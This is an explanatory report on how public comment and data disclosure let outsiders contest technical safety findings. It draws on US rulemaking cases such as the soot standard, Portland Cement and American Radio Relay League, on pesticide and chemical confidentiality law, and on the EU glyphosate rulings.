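# Public Comment as a Check on Technical Safety Findings

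## What it means to open a safety finding to public comment

In public comment, a government agency publishes a proposed decision, accepts written views on it from anyone, and considers those views before it decides. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires this procedure, which lawyers call notice and comment, for most new regulations. Many other developed countries consult particular stakeholders and do not usually ask everyone for views on a complete draft, as the regulation scholar Susan Dudley pointed out in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, a panel discussion on comments in rulemaking.

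Many decisions opened to public comment rest on a safety finding, which is a conclusion by an official or a developer, based on technical evidence, that a risk is or is not acceptable. Developers often set out their findings in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A risk report is a document in which an AI developer assesses the risks of its models and the measures it has taken against them.

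### One rule from proposal to court

The American limit on soot went through every stage. Soot here means fine particulate matter, or PM2.5, which can aggravate asthma and contribute to heart attacks. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the permitted annual average from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Industry groups and several states sued, and the D.C. Circuit, in *Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), went through the rule's history at length. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to national air standards.)

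The scientific review came first. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA Administrator to publish a summary of the latest knowledge about a pollutant and to base the limit on it. In 2020 the Administrator kept the limit at 12 after the agency's panel of outside scientific advisers failed to agree. The EPA reopened the question in 2021 under a new president and issued a supplement covering newer studies in May 2022. The panel, most of whose members were new, agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority favoured one between 10 and 11.

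In 2023 the EPA published notice of a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, lists what a notice must contain: the legal authority for the rule, its substance or the issues it covers, a summary, and details of the proceeding. The notice opens a docket, the public file of the proceeding, which holds the proposal, the supporting documents and the comments as they arrive. The supporting documents include the main data behind the finding, which the agency has a duty to disclose. Most dockets are on a single website, regulations.gov.

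The comment period commonly lasts 30 to 60 days, and anyone may submit a comment. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) explains that commenters need not give their names and that the Act does not require agencies to check the names they do give.

After the comment period closes, the agency must consider the comments and answer every significant one, meaning any that raises a point that could change the decision if true. Some commenters on the soot proposal suspected that the EPA was really pursuing climate policy. Others disputed its legal power to change the limit so soon after 2020. The EPA replied to both in a separate volume of responses well over a hundred pages long.

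The final rule appeared in March 2024 with a preamble, the published explanation in which an agency gives its reasons and responds to the comments. An agency may change a proposed rule in response to comments, but only within limits. K&L Gates' *DC Circuit Upholds EPA's PFAS Hazardous Substance Designations Under CERCLA* (2026), a law firm's note on another EPA case, gives the test, which is whether affected parties could reasonably have anticipated the final rule from the proposal. Lawyers call a rule that passes a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. An agency that wants to make larger changes must give notice again.

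The last step is judicial review. Courts apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to decide whether the agency reasoned adequately from the evidence before it. An agency fails if it relied on a factor the law excludes, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. The challengers alleged all four failings, and the D.C. Circuit rejected all of these claims on 26 June 2026.

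By then the government had changed sides. After the 2025 change of president, the EPA twice told the court that it would begin a new rulemaking to replace the limit, but in November it asked the judges to strike the limit down instead. An agency must normally go through notice and comment again to repeal a rule, and Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, reads the EPA's request as an attempt to avoid that. The court refused the request. On 28 August 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*.

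### The finding and the choice

A policy choice is a decision about what to do, how much protection to give and who should pay for it. In principle it comes after the safety finding, and some laws keep the two in separate documents. In May 2026 the EPA found that the industrial chemical 1,2-dichloroethane poses an unreasonable risk to health under 15 conditions of use, mainly through workplace exposure. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, notes that the agency did so without considering costs. The EPA has yet to write a second rule on what to do about the risk.

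Most rules combine a scientific finding with a policy judgment, and the soot limit shows why the two are hard to separate. The Supreme Court has described particulate matter as a pollutant with no safe threshold, harmful at any concentration above zero, so no study can determine what the limit should be. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA Administrator to choose a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and how much margin is adequate cannot be measured.

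Each epidemiological study reports an average concentration for the places it covered, and the two Administrators used these averages differently. The Administrator of 2020 kept the existing limit of 12 because the mean of the averages, 13.5, was above it. His successor took the lowest average in the key American studies, 9.3, and set the limit slightly below it, at 9. The difference came partly from new evidence, since the study with the 9.3 average was recent, and partly from a decision about how cautious to be. The industry groups argued that the EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10. They had some basis for this, because the agency had accepted that a limit 15 to 18 percent above the study average, roughly 10.7 to 11, would generally keep people below the exposures with the strongest evidence of harm. The Administrator chose 9 to protect those living where the air is worst. The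 D.C. Circuit held that he was entitled to make that choice about whom to protect, while adding that the evidence might have supported other limits too.

Because of this distinction, a commenter can challenge the finding by arguing that the EPA misread a study, but in a soot proceeding it won't help to argue that the limit will cost too much, even if the figures are accurate. The Supreme Court has held that the law forbids the EPA to weigh costs when it sets these limits. Judges also give agencies what the court called "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data, so a commenter who merely prefers another reasonable reading of the evidence is unlikely to win in court. The comment period is probably the best chance that reading will get.

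### What comment is for

The most obvious purpose of public comment is to catch mistakes. Reeve Bull of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, told the Regulatory Transparency Project panel that the 1946 Act's drafters wanted to collect knowledge scattered through society that officials would not otherwise have. In the soot case, the judges similarly described the procedure as a chance to argue that the EPA had overlooked relevant studies.

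A second purpose is to hear from the people a rule will affect. GAO reports that courts and others have cited fair treatment of those people as a benefit of public comment, along with better rules and political accountability. Their comments can also reveal mistakes, since a worker may know that nobody on the night shift wears the respirator an exposure model assumes. But hearing from them serves this second purpose even when their comments contain nothing new.

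Comments also build the record on which a court will later judge the rule. In the soot case, industry lawyers argued that the EPA was relying on a legal power it had not claimed at the time. The judges found the claim in the agency's responses to comments, along with its denial of any climate motive. The record helped the agency on both points only because commenters had forced it to state its position in writing. Industry groups had also complained in their comments that the EPA left out relevant studies, but they did not pursue the point on appeal, so the court never ruled on it.

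The remaining purpose, legitimacy, is the most contested of the four. In the committee draft *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), the Administrative Conference repeats its view that public input can make decisions more legitimate and increase support for them. Bull observed that members of the public tend to treat a comment as a vote, while agencies mostly look for information, and the Act gives no weight to the number of comments. Steven Balla, a political scientist on the same panel, added motives that have little to do with the text of a rule: a large campaign draws political attention, and it shows a group's members that the group is putting their subscriptions to use. These purposes can conflict, because ten toxicologists might be enough to find the errors in a risk assessment, but hardly anyone would consider them the public.

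### Other ways in

Commenting on a proposed rule is one of several ways an outsider can contest a safety finding. The main American channels differ a good deal in what the agency must do in response.

| Channel | Who may use it | When | Reply owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Anyone, named or anonymous | During the comment period | An answer to every significant comment |
| Environmental impact statement: a document setting out a planned government action's environmental effects and the alternatives to it | Anyone, where the agency invites comment | Usually while the statement is in preparation | Varies with each agency's own procedures |
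| Licence, for example for a reactor | Anyone, where the agency invites comment; only those with a stake of their own can demand a hearing | In a set window after the agency announces the application | A ruling on the hearing request, with reasons |
| Request for correction: a formal demand under the Information Quality Act that an agency correct information it has published | People whom the information affects | After publication | A written decision, which the requester can ask the agency to reconsider |
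| Petition, such as a citizen petition to the Food and Drug Administration | Any interested person | At any time | A decision, with reasons if the agency refuses |

The entry for impact statements would have been more definite two years ago. The Environmental Law Institute's *Goodbye, Public Participation?* reports that the White House's environmental council revoked the government-wide rules on these statements, effective April 2025. The council invited comments on the revocation but said in the same notice that the comments would not affect the President's decision.

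An advantage of a petition is that the outsider picks the subject. Campaigners against fluoride in drinking water petitioned the EPA for a ban and eventually won a court order requiring the agency to regulate. An appeals court threw out the order in May 2026 without deciding whether fluoride at the usual dose is a health risk, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*.

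### How many comments arrive

In *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), Christopher Marcum and Taunton Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal officials, analysed 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets. The average number of comments per year rose from about 46,000 in 2000 to 2007 to about 279,000 in 2008 to 2015, and then to 1.52 million in 2016 to 2025. Agencies did not open more dockets to match. A few dockets drew enormous responses, and such dockets have become more frequent.

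The two totals give an average of about 317 comments per docket, but very few dockets receive close to that number. Balla wrote for the Regulatory Transparency Project that most proposed rules have historically drawn a few dozen comments and at most a couple of hundred, typically long, substantive ones from organisations that deal with the agency regularly. A handful of rules draw more than 100,000. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the extreme cases are large enough to dominate the total. Marcum and Paine found that the tail has grown heavier over time.

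Members of the panel disagreed about how much participation had changed. Michael Livermore, a law professor, argued that the internet had turned an insiders' process into a form of popular politics. Balla thought that participation had stayed remarkably stable, apart from the size of the biggest campaigns. The newer figures seem to support Balla's view for typical rules and Livermore's for famous ones.

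The data are incomplete. They cover published comments, which can be fewer than an agency received, and the website's public counter of submissions could until recently be inflated. Figures from before 2007 are patchy because agencies moved onto the site gradually. The largest case is missing because the Federal Communications Commission runs its own system. Its proposals on net neutrality drew more than 20 million comments, many from bots.

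### When agencies may skip it

The Act exempts some rules from notice and comment, including those on military and foreign affairs, grants, loans and benefits, and an agency's internal procedure. Congress sometimes waives the requirement in a particular law. To skip notice and comment for any other rule, an agency must find "good cause" to believe that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and give its reasons in the rule.

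The draft from the Administrative Conference of the United States takes its definitions of these terms from case law. Comment is impracticable when waiting would stop the agency from doing its job in time, and unnecessary when the rule is too minor to interest the public. It is contrary to the public interest in the rare case where the procedure itself would do harm. The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Act gives the example of an aviation board that learns from a crash investigation that it must change a rule at once.

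Agencies that skip the notice often take comments anyway. With an interim final rule, they put the rule into force first and ask for comments afterwards. With a direct final rule, they announce a date on which it will take effect unless someone objects. GAO examined 116 interim final rules with large economic effects from January 2013 to January 2025 and found that agencies had cited good cause for 82 and asked for comments on 115. But for 64 of the 116, the agency had issued no later final rule in which it could have responded to the comments.

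Issuing rules without prior notice and comment has drawn much more attention since January 2025. In *Access Denied*, a report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Minovi and Choiniere (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July of that year by six agencies (the EPA and the departments of Agriculture, Energy, Health and Human Services, the Interior and Transportation). Of these, 182, or 31 percent, had no prior notice and comment. About 45 percent of the 182 were outright final rules, which normally leave no room for comment even afterwards, according to the group's blog post *President Trump Is Shutting Out the US Public from Government Decisions*. The 31 percent share does not prove abuse, because agencies issue many routine rules on which nobody wants to comment. GAO's work does not provide a baseline either, since it counted only major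 rules.

*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes several legal grounds for skipping public comment that go beyond past practice. The White House has told agencies to treat comment as unnecessary when they repeal a regulation they now consider unlawful, though few agencies had done so before. The Department of Energy repealed a rule on shower heads with no explanation except that the President had ordered it. The Department of Health and Human Services dropped a policy, in place since 1971, of inviting comment on grant and benefit rules that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts from the comment requirement.

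Courts have pushed back on some of this, but their rulings can come late. In July 2025 the EPA used an interim final rule to postpone pollution deadlines for steel mills to April 2027, citing good cause. Environmental groups sued that month. In December the agency issued a final rule that took account of comments. In July 2026, when the mills had already had their extension for a year, the D.C. Circuit (2026) dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot. The judges reasoned that they could no longer offer any useful remedy, even if the EPA had lacked good cause.

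## Getting the data behind a safety finding

To test a technical finding, a commenter needs much of the information the agency's own scientists had. Raw data can show that one odd reading skews an average, and a description of the methods helps the commenter judge whether the readings are reliable. If the finding comes from a computer model, the commenter needs its code and assumptions. Studies the agency rejected are also useful, since they may contradict the finding.

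Courts require American agencies to disclose the technical studies and data they rely on, early enough for people to comment. Lawyers call this requirement the Portland Cement doctrine, after a dispute about dust from cement kilns. Agencies do not have to disclose everything behind a safety finding.

### The cases behind the duty

On 3 August 1971 the EPA proposed a limit on dust from new cement plants, and on 16 December it adopted the limit at 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed to the kiln. By law, new plants had to be able to meet the limit, and the EPA's main evidence that they could was a test at a single kiln with fabric filters. More than 200 parties commented, but they had only a brief summary of the results because the agency's background document did not identify the plant or describe the test methods.

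The test details came out in mid-April 1972, four months after the final rule. One manufacturer gave them to Ralph Striker, an engineer who had designed emission controls for cement plants. He concluded that bad sampling had roughly halved the EPA's reported result of 0.202 pounds per ton, and he put the correct figure near 0.404. If he was right, the plant that was supposed to show the limit was achievable had exceeded it by about a third. The industry's association alleged other blunders, such as someone pouring liquid from the third run into a beaker from the second. The EPA had also tested a kiln in Oregon, which exceeded the proposed limit at first but measured below 0.30 pounds per ton with a revised test method.

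In October 1972 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back so that the EPA could consider Striker's analysis. The agency put the analysis in the file but did not answer it. The judges sent the rule back again in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). They said it was a critical defect that the EPA had released the test details late and had apparently refused to respond to criticism of them. They also said an agency should generally disclose the basis of a rule when it proposes the rule, or as the material becomes available if a legal deadline makes that impossible. The EPA's lawyers had argued that the tests were not the primary basis for the limit, but the judges did not let them abandon reasons the agency had published.

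In the next case, the agency never released its science. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote a rule for hot-smoked fish after several cases of botulism from fish caught in inland waters. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp*, a case summary for law students, processors had to heat brined fish to 180 degrees Fahrenheit for at least 30 minutes if the water in the fish was 3.5 percent salt. Processors commented that this would make whitefish unsaleable. The Bureau of Commercial Fisheries also objected and suggested other methods, according to LSD.law, another summary service. Without the FDA's studies, neither could check whether the temperature and salt figures made sense for whitefish.

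In April 1976 the government asked a federal court to stop a Brooklyn company from smoking fish until it complied, as the trial judge recorded in *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1976). The company won on appeal the following year. According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that when a rule rests on a scientific decision, interested parties should be able to see and comment on the supporting science.

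The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later tried releasing only parts of its studies. In October 2004 it allowed companies to send broadband signals along power lines, citing its own field tests and finding a low risk of harmful interference with radio users. A league of amateur radio operators had already requested the agency's studies under the Freedom of Information Act and received one document. In December 2004, when the rule was already final, the FCC answered a second request by releasing five studies with parts of some pages blacked out. It described the missing passages as preliminary results and staff opinions that it had not relied on. But it left some headings visible, including "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines).

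In *American Radio Relay League v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to publish in full the studies it had relied on and take comments on them. The judges had read the hidden passages in private and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and discussion of the methods. The majority held that the agency was free to believe only part of a study, but could not rely on the study and conceal the passages that might count against its decision. The FCC had raised no other ground for confidentiality, so the judges did not have to consider trade secrets.

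### Whether the statute requires disclosure

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the notice-and-comment provision, requires only a notice, a chance to submit "data, views, or arguments", consideration of what people submit, and a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The text of the Act does not mention a duty to disclose the data behind a safety finding.

Five years after *Portland Cement*, the Supreme Court warned lower courts against adding to that list. The Atomic Energy Commission had made a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel without allowing cross-examination or discovery (a right to demand evidence from the other side). An environmental group complained, and the D.C. Circuit found the agency's procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), reprinted in part in Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*. The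 Court held that section 553 generally sets the maximum procedure that courts may impose on agencies making rules, and that any exceptions are "extremely rare".

Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge and now on the Supreme Court, relied on *Vermont Yankee* in a separate opinion in the radio case. He wrote that *Portland Cement* "stands on a shaky legal foundation" and conflicts with the text of section 553, though he allowed that disclosure might sometimes be good policy. He also blamed such court-made requirements for making rulemaking slow and difficult. He still voted with the majority on disclosure, because a three-judge panel has to follow the court's precedents, and dissented on a different issue.

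The majority answered that no statute required the procedures in *Vermont Yankee*, whereas disclosure is part of the notice and opportunity to comment that section 553 requires. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, gives a related justification that courts have used. The Act requires agencies to consider comments, and that consideration means little if commenters can't see the evidence. Striker, for example, could not have written his analysis from the summary the EPA first published.

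Judge David Tatel, who joined the majority, added an argument from a different part of the Act. Section 706 requires courts to review "the whole record", and a study on which an agency relied is part of that record, including the passages that weaken the agency's case. This argument has firmer support in the text than the one from section 553, but it is less useful to commenters because a document could reach the judges without having been available during the comment period.

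Kavanaugh's argument seems stronger on the text of section 553 alone, but courts have seldom read the Act so literally. Levin points out that the Supreme Court declared in 2015 that agencies must respond to significant comments, which the Act does not expressly require either, and that the Court did not treat *Vermont Yankee* as an obstacle. He doubts that Kavanaugh could find many colleagues willing to abandon that duty. His prediction offers defenders of *Portland Cement* only limited reassurance, because the duty to disclose data still depends on lower-court decisions.

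### Recent rulings

Courts were still enforcing the duty in 2025 and 2026, and the fullest recent discussion comes from a case about airline fees. In 2022 the Department of Transportation proposed that airlines show baggage and cancellation charges at the start of a search for flights, but said it could not quantify whether the benefits would exceed the costs. Comments closed in April 2023. In the final rule, a year later, the department estimated net benefits of $30.3 million to $254 million a year, with a 53 percent probability that they would be positive. The low figure depended on a study dated December 2023, in which 46 percent of student participants considered baggage fees when looking for a flight. The airlines' trade association had argued for 20 percent, the share of passengers who pay to check a first bag. Nobody outside the department had a chance to ask whether students resemble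 other passengers.

Three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sent the rule back in *Airlines for America v. Department of Transportation* (2025). They distinguished critical data from supplementary data, which an agency may add after the comment period because it only expands on or confirms what the public has already seen. They cited a 1989 case in which the EPA had updated a business database after commenters called it outdated. The student study did not build on anything the public had seen, and it supplied a basic assumption of the estimate. The department argued that it had invited comments on how to quantify the benefits, but the judges replied that a general invitation did not excuse it from showing people the study.

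That opinion is no longer binding. The Fifth Circuit (2025) vacated it in October so that the full court could rehear the case. The following February, in *Airlines for America v. United States Department of Transportation* (2026), all 17 judges who sat agreed to strike the rule down. By then the department, under a new president, had conceded that it broke the law by not taking comments on the study. The ruling shows that a study added too late for comment can invalidate an entire rule, but it does little to settle the dispute over section 553, because neither side contested the duty. It also let the new administration remove its predecessor's rule without another round of comment, much as the EPA tried to do with the soot limit.

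Sixteen days later, opponents of another EPA decision cited the ruling to the D.C. Circuit. The EPA had designated two industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances. Fox Rothschild's *Parties Trade Post-Argument Letters Over EPA's PFAS Hazardous Substance Designation* (2026) describes the parties' disagreement over whether the agency's cost analysis was critical information that it should have disclosed with the proposal. The challengers lost. Barnes & Thornburg's *DC Circuit Upholds the EPA's Designation of PFOA and PFOS* explains that the EPA had published an earlier economic assessment with the proposal and asked for comment on the subject, and the judges considered the final analysis a logical outgrowth of both. An agency that publishes an early version of its analysis therefore has a good chance of defending a much fuller one later.

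The duty only ensures that people entitled to comment can do so usefully, so it doesn't help when an agency skips the comment period, which Hart-Curran and Kranz found agencies doing more often.

### What an agency must release

| Material | Position in these cases |
|---|---|
| Raw data | The agency must release critical data from tests on which it relied. The main rulings concerned tests by agencies or their contractors, so they are weaker support for demanding data that an outside researcher holds. |
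| Methods | The agency must release them if readers need them to understand the data. |
| Model code | Unsettled. The D.C. Circuit criticised the FCC for relying on computer modelling results that were missing from the record. It also warned against omissions that make results impossible to reproduce, which helps an argument for releasing code. |
| Assumptions | The agency must release any that are critical to its estimate. |
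| Rejected studies | The agency can withhold a study on which it did not rely at all. It must release the unfavourable parts of a study it did use. |

The rule on rejected studies leaves a large gap because, as Tatel acknowledged, an agency can keep a study out of the record simply by declining to rely on it. The obvious way to get such a study is a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's exemption for internal deliberations protects opinions and recommendations, but in the radio case the D.C. Circuit repeated an older ruling that the exemption does not cover purely factual reports and scientific studies.

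### Showing that the missing data mattered

A challenger usually cannot win in court just by proving that an agency withheld something. Section 706 requires judges to take account of "prejudicial error", so the challenger must also show that the failure did some harm. Otherwise, a missing appendix that nobody would have disputed could undo years of work on a rule. The judges in the cement case applied a similar test to comments about data. They wanted a commenter to show both that the testers had made a sampling mistake and why it might have affected the result.

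Challengers therefore have to explain why a document matters when they may not have read it. Courts have made this easier by keeping the standard fairly low. In the radio case, the league had to show that it had "something useful to say" about the hidden pages, and the visible headings were enough to show this. In the airline case, the three judges reasoned that criticism of one input might have changed the decision, because the agency put the chance of a net benefit at 53 percent and said its result was highly sensitive to that input.

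A successful challenger often gets only the documents and another chance to comment. The D.C. Circuit sent the cement and radio rules back to the agencies without striking them down.

### How to ask for the data

On the day the proposal appears, a commenter should start comparing the docket's index of supporting documents with every study, test and model the agency cites. In 1971 a careful reader would have noticed that the EPA based its limit on a kiln test without identifying the kiln.

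The next step is to write to the contact named in the notice and ask for each missing file by title, including data tables, test protocols and model inputs. It makes sense to send a Freedom of Information Act request at the same time, but not to depend on it, since the radio league received its redacted studies two months after the rule was final. If the files are late, the commenter should request an extension before the deadline and explain how long the analysis will take. The agency may refuse, but the docket will then contain a record of the request.

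The comment should record whatever information is still missing. A cement maker could have written that the proposal depended on one test, that the EPA had not described the sampling, and that an error of 50 percent would put the plant above the limit. This tells the agency what to release and begins to make the case for harm if the dispute reaches court. It also preserves the objection, because the D.C. Circuit generally limits challengers to objections they made to the agency. The court relaxed that rule for the cement makers only because the EPA had released its test details so late. The Fifth Circuit has been more willing to consider legal arguments that nobody raised in comments, but a commenter rarely knows which court will hear the case.

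Commenters should keep checking the docket after the comment period closes. If the agency adds a study, they should promptly object in writing, say what they would challenge in it, and ask the agency to reopen comments. Those who wait can lose in court, as happened in a 2006 case against the FCC. The agency had put a study on the record two months before its final order, and the challenger lost because it had not objected in time. If the rule is already final, some agencies accept petitions for reconsideration, which the radio league used to press its complaint before going to court. One of the cement makers instead took Striker's analysis directly to the court and asked the judges to make the EPA consider it.

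## Reviewing safety findings when the data are confidential

The rulings on disclosure mostly concerned tests that agencies had run or paid for. For pesticides and many industrial chemicals, the company that wants to sell the product commissions the safety studies, owns them and gives them to the regulator. It often asks the regulator to keep parts of them secret as confidential business information, which the law shields from publication because of its commercial value.

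Regulators rely on company studies largely because testing is expensive. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court repeated a trial judge's findings that a new pesticide could take 14 to 22 years to develop and typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several of those years. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it gave the EPA. If the government paid instead, taxpayers would finance research for a private product. But when the company pays, the party with the most to gain from a reassuring result chooses the laboratory.

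### Pesticide studies in the United States

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it. The original 1947 law did not mention disclosure of safety data, and officials kept the data private. In 1972 Congress allowed companies to mark parts of their submissions as trade secrets but did not define the term. The EPA thought it covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued and won rulings that the term could also cover toxicity data, which stopped the EPA from releasing much of the evidence behind its decisions.

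Since 1978, section 10 of FIFRA has given the public access to the aims, methods and results of any test on a registered pesticide. It withholds manufacturing and quality control processes, the identity and percentage of inert ingredients (the chemicals that dissolve, dilute or stabilise the active one), and the methods for measuring those ingredients. The EPA can release even these if it finds that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, but it must normally give the company 30 days' notice, during which the company can go to court.

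The section applies to pesticides that are "registered or previously registered", so on its face it does not help a scientist who wants the studies on a new active ingredient before the EPA approves it. A comment would be most useful at that stage.

Section 10 is also meant to keep the data away from competitors. Without the owner's consent, the EPA may not knowingly give a study to anyone who works for a company that makes or sells pesticides outside the United States, or to anyone who intends to pass it on to such a company. The EPA therefore asks each requester to sign an "Affirmation of Non-multinational Status", and lying on the form is a crime. The agency records who has seen the data and tells the owner their names and affiliations.

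A toxicologist who signs the form can check the company's calculations and criticise them in a comment. Attaching the study itself is riskier, because the signer has promised not to let the data reach a foreign manufacturer, even through negligence, and any manufacturer can read the docket on its public website. If the study is left out, other commenters may be unable to check the criticism without signing the form themselves. The law does allow the EPA to disclose relevant information to anyone in a public proceeding on whether a pesticide causes unreasonable harm, subject to other limits in the same section, so a commenter can ask the agency to put the study in the docket.

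### Monsanto's constitutional challenge

Monsanto argued that the 1978 changes took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It objected to public disclosure and to a rule that let the EPA use one company's data when considering a competitor's application. The trial judge agreed on both points and barred the EPA from applying these parts of the law.

The Supreme Court overturned that order in June 1984. It accepted that trade secrets are property, but held that the government takes them only if it defeats an expectation of secrecy that the company could reasonably have held. The answer therefore depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study:

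| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for material marked as a trade secret | Disclosure may be a taking, and the company can claim compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | Disclosure of most safety data | No taking |

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the oldest studies. Before 1972, a criminal statute already forbade officials to reveal trade secrets, and she thought companies could reasonably have relied on it.

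Under the ruling, legislators can make public disclosure of a company's data a condition of selling a product, provided they announce the condition before the company submits the data. If they open files they had promised to keep confidential, the government may have to compensate the owner, but the owner cannot use a claim for compensation to block the release.

### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals such as the solvent 1,2-dichloroethane. Section 14, as it stands in the U.S. Code, protects confidential business information but not health and safety studies. The exclusion also covers studies of new chemicals that a company must report to the EPA before making them, so an outsider can request these studies earlier than those for a new pesticide. The Environmental Defense Fund (2018), an advocacy group, pointed out that the Act's definition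 of a health and safety study includes the underlying information.

The EPA still may not release anything from a study that would disclose how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. People have argued for years about whether this restriction allows a company to hide the name of the chemical tested. Without the name, a reader cannot compare the study with other research on the same substance. Industry lawyers writing in the Chemical Regulation Reporter (2012) urged the EPA to reconsider its policy of disclosing names. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, replied that a name deserves protection only if it would reveal a process or a proportion. The law's current text mentions molecular structures, but only those that would disclose a process or a proportion, which seems closer to Earthjustice's position.

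Congress rewrote the section in 2016 to make companies justify their claims. A company must now state that it has kept the information confidential, that no other federal law requires its release, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that a rival could not easily discover the information by reverse engineering. It must also support most claims with evidence, which a company official must certify as true. It does not have to provide evidence for some categories of information, including manufacturing processes, customers, sales information and the identity of a chemical not yet on the market.

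The EPA must review every claim to hide the identity of a marketed chemical and at least 25 percent of the other claims that need evidence, normally within 90 days. A claim stands if the agency misses the deadline. Protection for these claims lasts ten years, and the company can renew it any number of times by justifying it again. The EPA set out the procedures in its rule *Confidential Business Information Claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. Section 14 of TSCA was still in force in June 2026.

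An outsider can use the Freedom of Information Act to request a document that a company claims is confidential. If the EPA needs to decide whether the material is confidential in order to answer, it must review the claim and make the company defend it. A commenter on a risk evaluation can also ask the EPA to demand new evidence for a claim when disclosure would help the evaluation, though the agency can refuse.

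The Act allows access under a confidentiality agreement for only a short list of people, which does not include a university toxicologist who wants to write a comment. State and tribal governments can get protected information to enforce a law, doctors and nurses can get it to treat a patient, and government health or environmental professionals can get it to respond to an exposure.

### The glyphosate rulings

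Europe's main dispute over secret studies concerned glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA explained the difference by saying it had considered studies the cancer agency had not assessed. Some were unpublished company studies, so outsiders could not check the explanation.

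Four members of the European Parliament requested the studies in March 2016. According to the EU General Court's judgment in *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), EFSA identified 75 unpublished studies and released their raw data and tables of results in December 2016. It withheld the sections on materials, experimental conditions and methods, and the discussion of results. EFSA argued that publishing these sections could harm the owners' commercial interests and that scientists could check its assessment without them. The four members sued over 12 studies they considered most crucial to the cancer finding. Anthony Tweedale, who had asked for two toxicity studies in 2014, brought a separate case, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*.

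The court ruled against EFSA in both cases on 7 March 2019. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information that "relates to emissions into the environment", and a company's commercial interests cannot outweigh it. EFSA argued in *Hautala* that feeding high doses to rats and mice in a laboratory had nothing to do with emissions. The judges replied that a study's purpose matters more than where or how scientists carried it out, and that these studies were meant to establish what glyphosate does to people exposed to it. They added that if EFSA were right, it would have cleared glyphosate using data unrelated to anyone's actual exposure.

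The reasoning may not extend far beyond pesticides. It depends on farmers deliberately releasing glyphosate into the environment, and the judges noted that selling a product is not generally enough. A company could argue that the rule does not cover a sweetener. The rulings widened access to the studies but did not change the safety finding. They also came too late for the decision that had prompted the requests, because the European Commission had renewed glyphosate's approval in December 2017.

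### Publishing the studies first

The EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* in June 2019, partly in response to a citizens' initiative about glyphosate, and it took effect in 2021. EFSA now has to publish industry studies near the start of an assessment, without waiting for a request. A company can ask EFSA to keep particular items confidential, and EFSA decides whether to agree.

EFSA's *Public consultations* lists the points at which outsiders can comment on an application. When a company seeks to renew an approval, EFSA invites comments on the studies it plans to run and on their design, so commenters can point out that an experiment has too few animals or the wrong doses before it is run. For both new applications and renewals, EFSA consults on the public version of the application once it has accepted the application as valid. For pesticides, EFSA also consults on the draft assessment,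 which a national authority prepares. EFSA publishes all the comments when a consultation closes.

The regulation also requires that EFSA be told of all studies relevant to an application, including those outsiders might otherwise never hear about, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA puts F&B at 'competitive disadvantage'* (2025). This makes it harder for a company to run five experiments and submit only the best three. The Commission can also ask EFSA to commission further studies, which gives someone who doubts a company's result a possible route to a new experiment, though only the Commission can start it.

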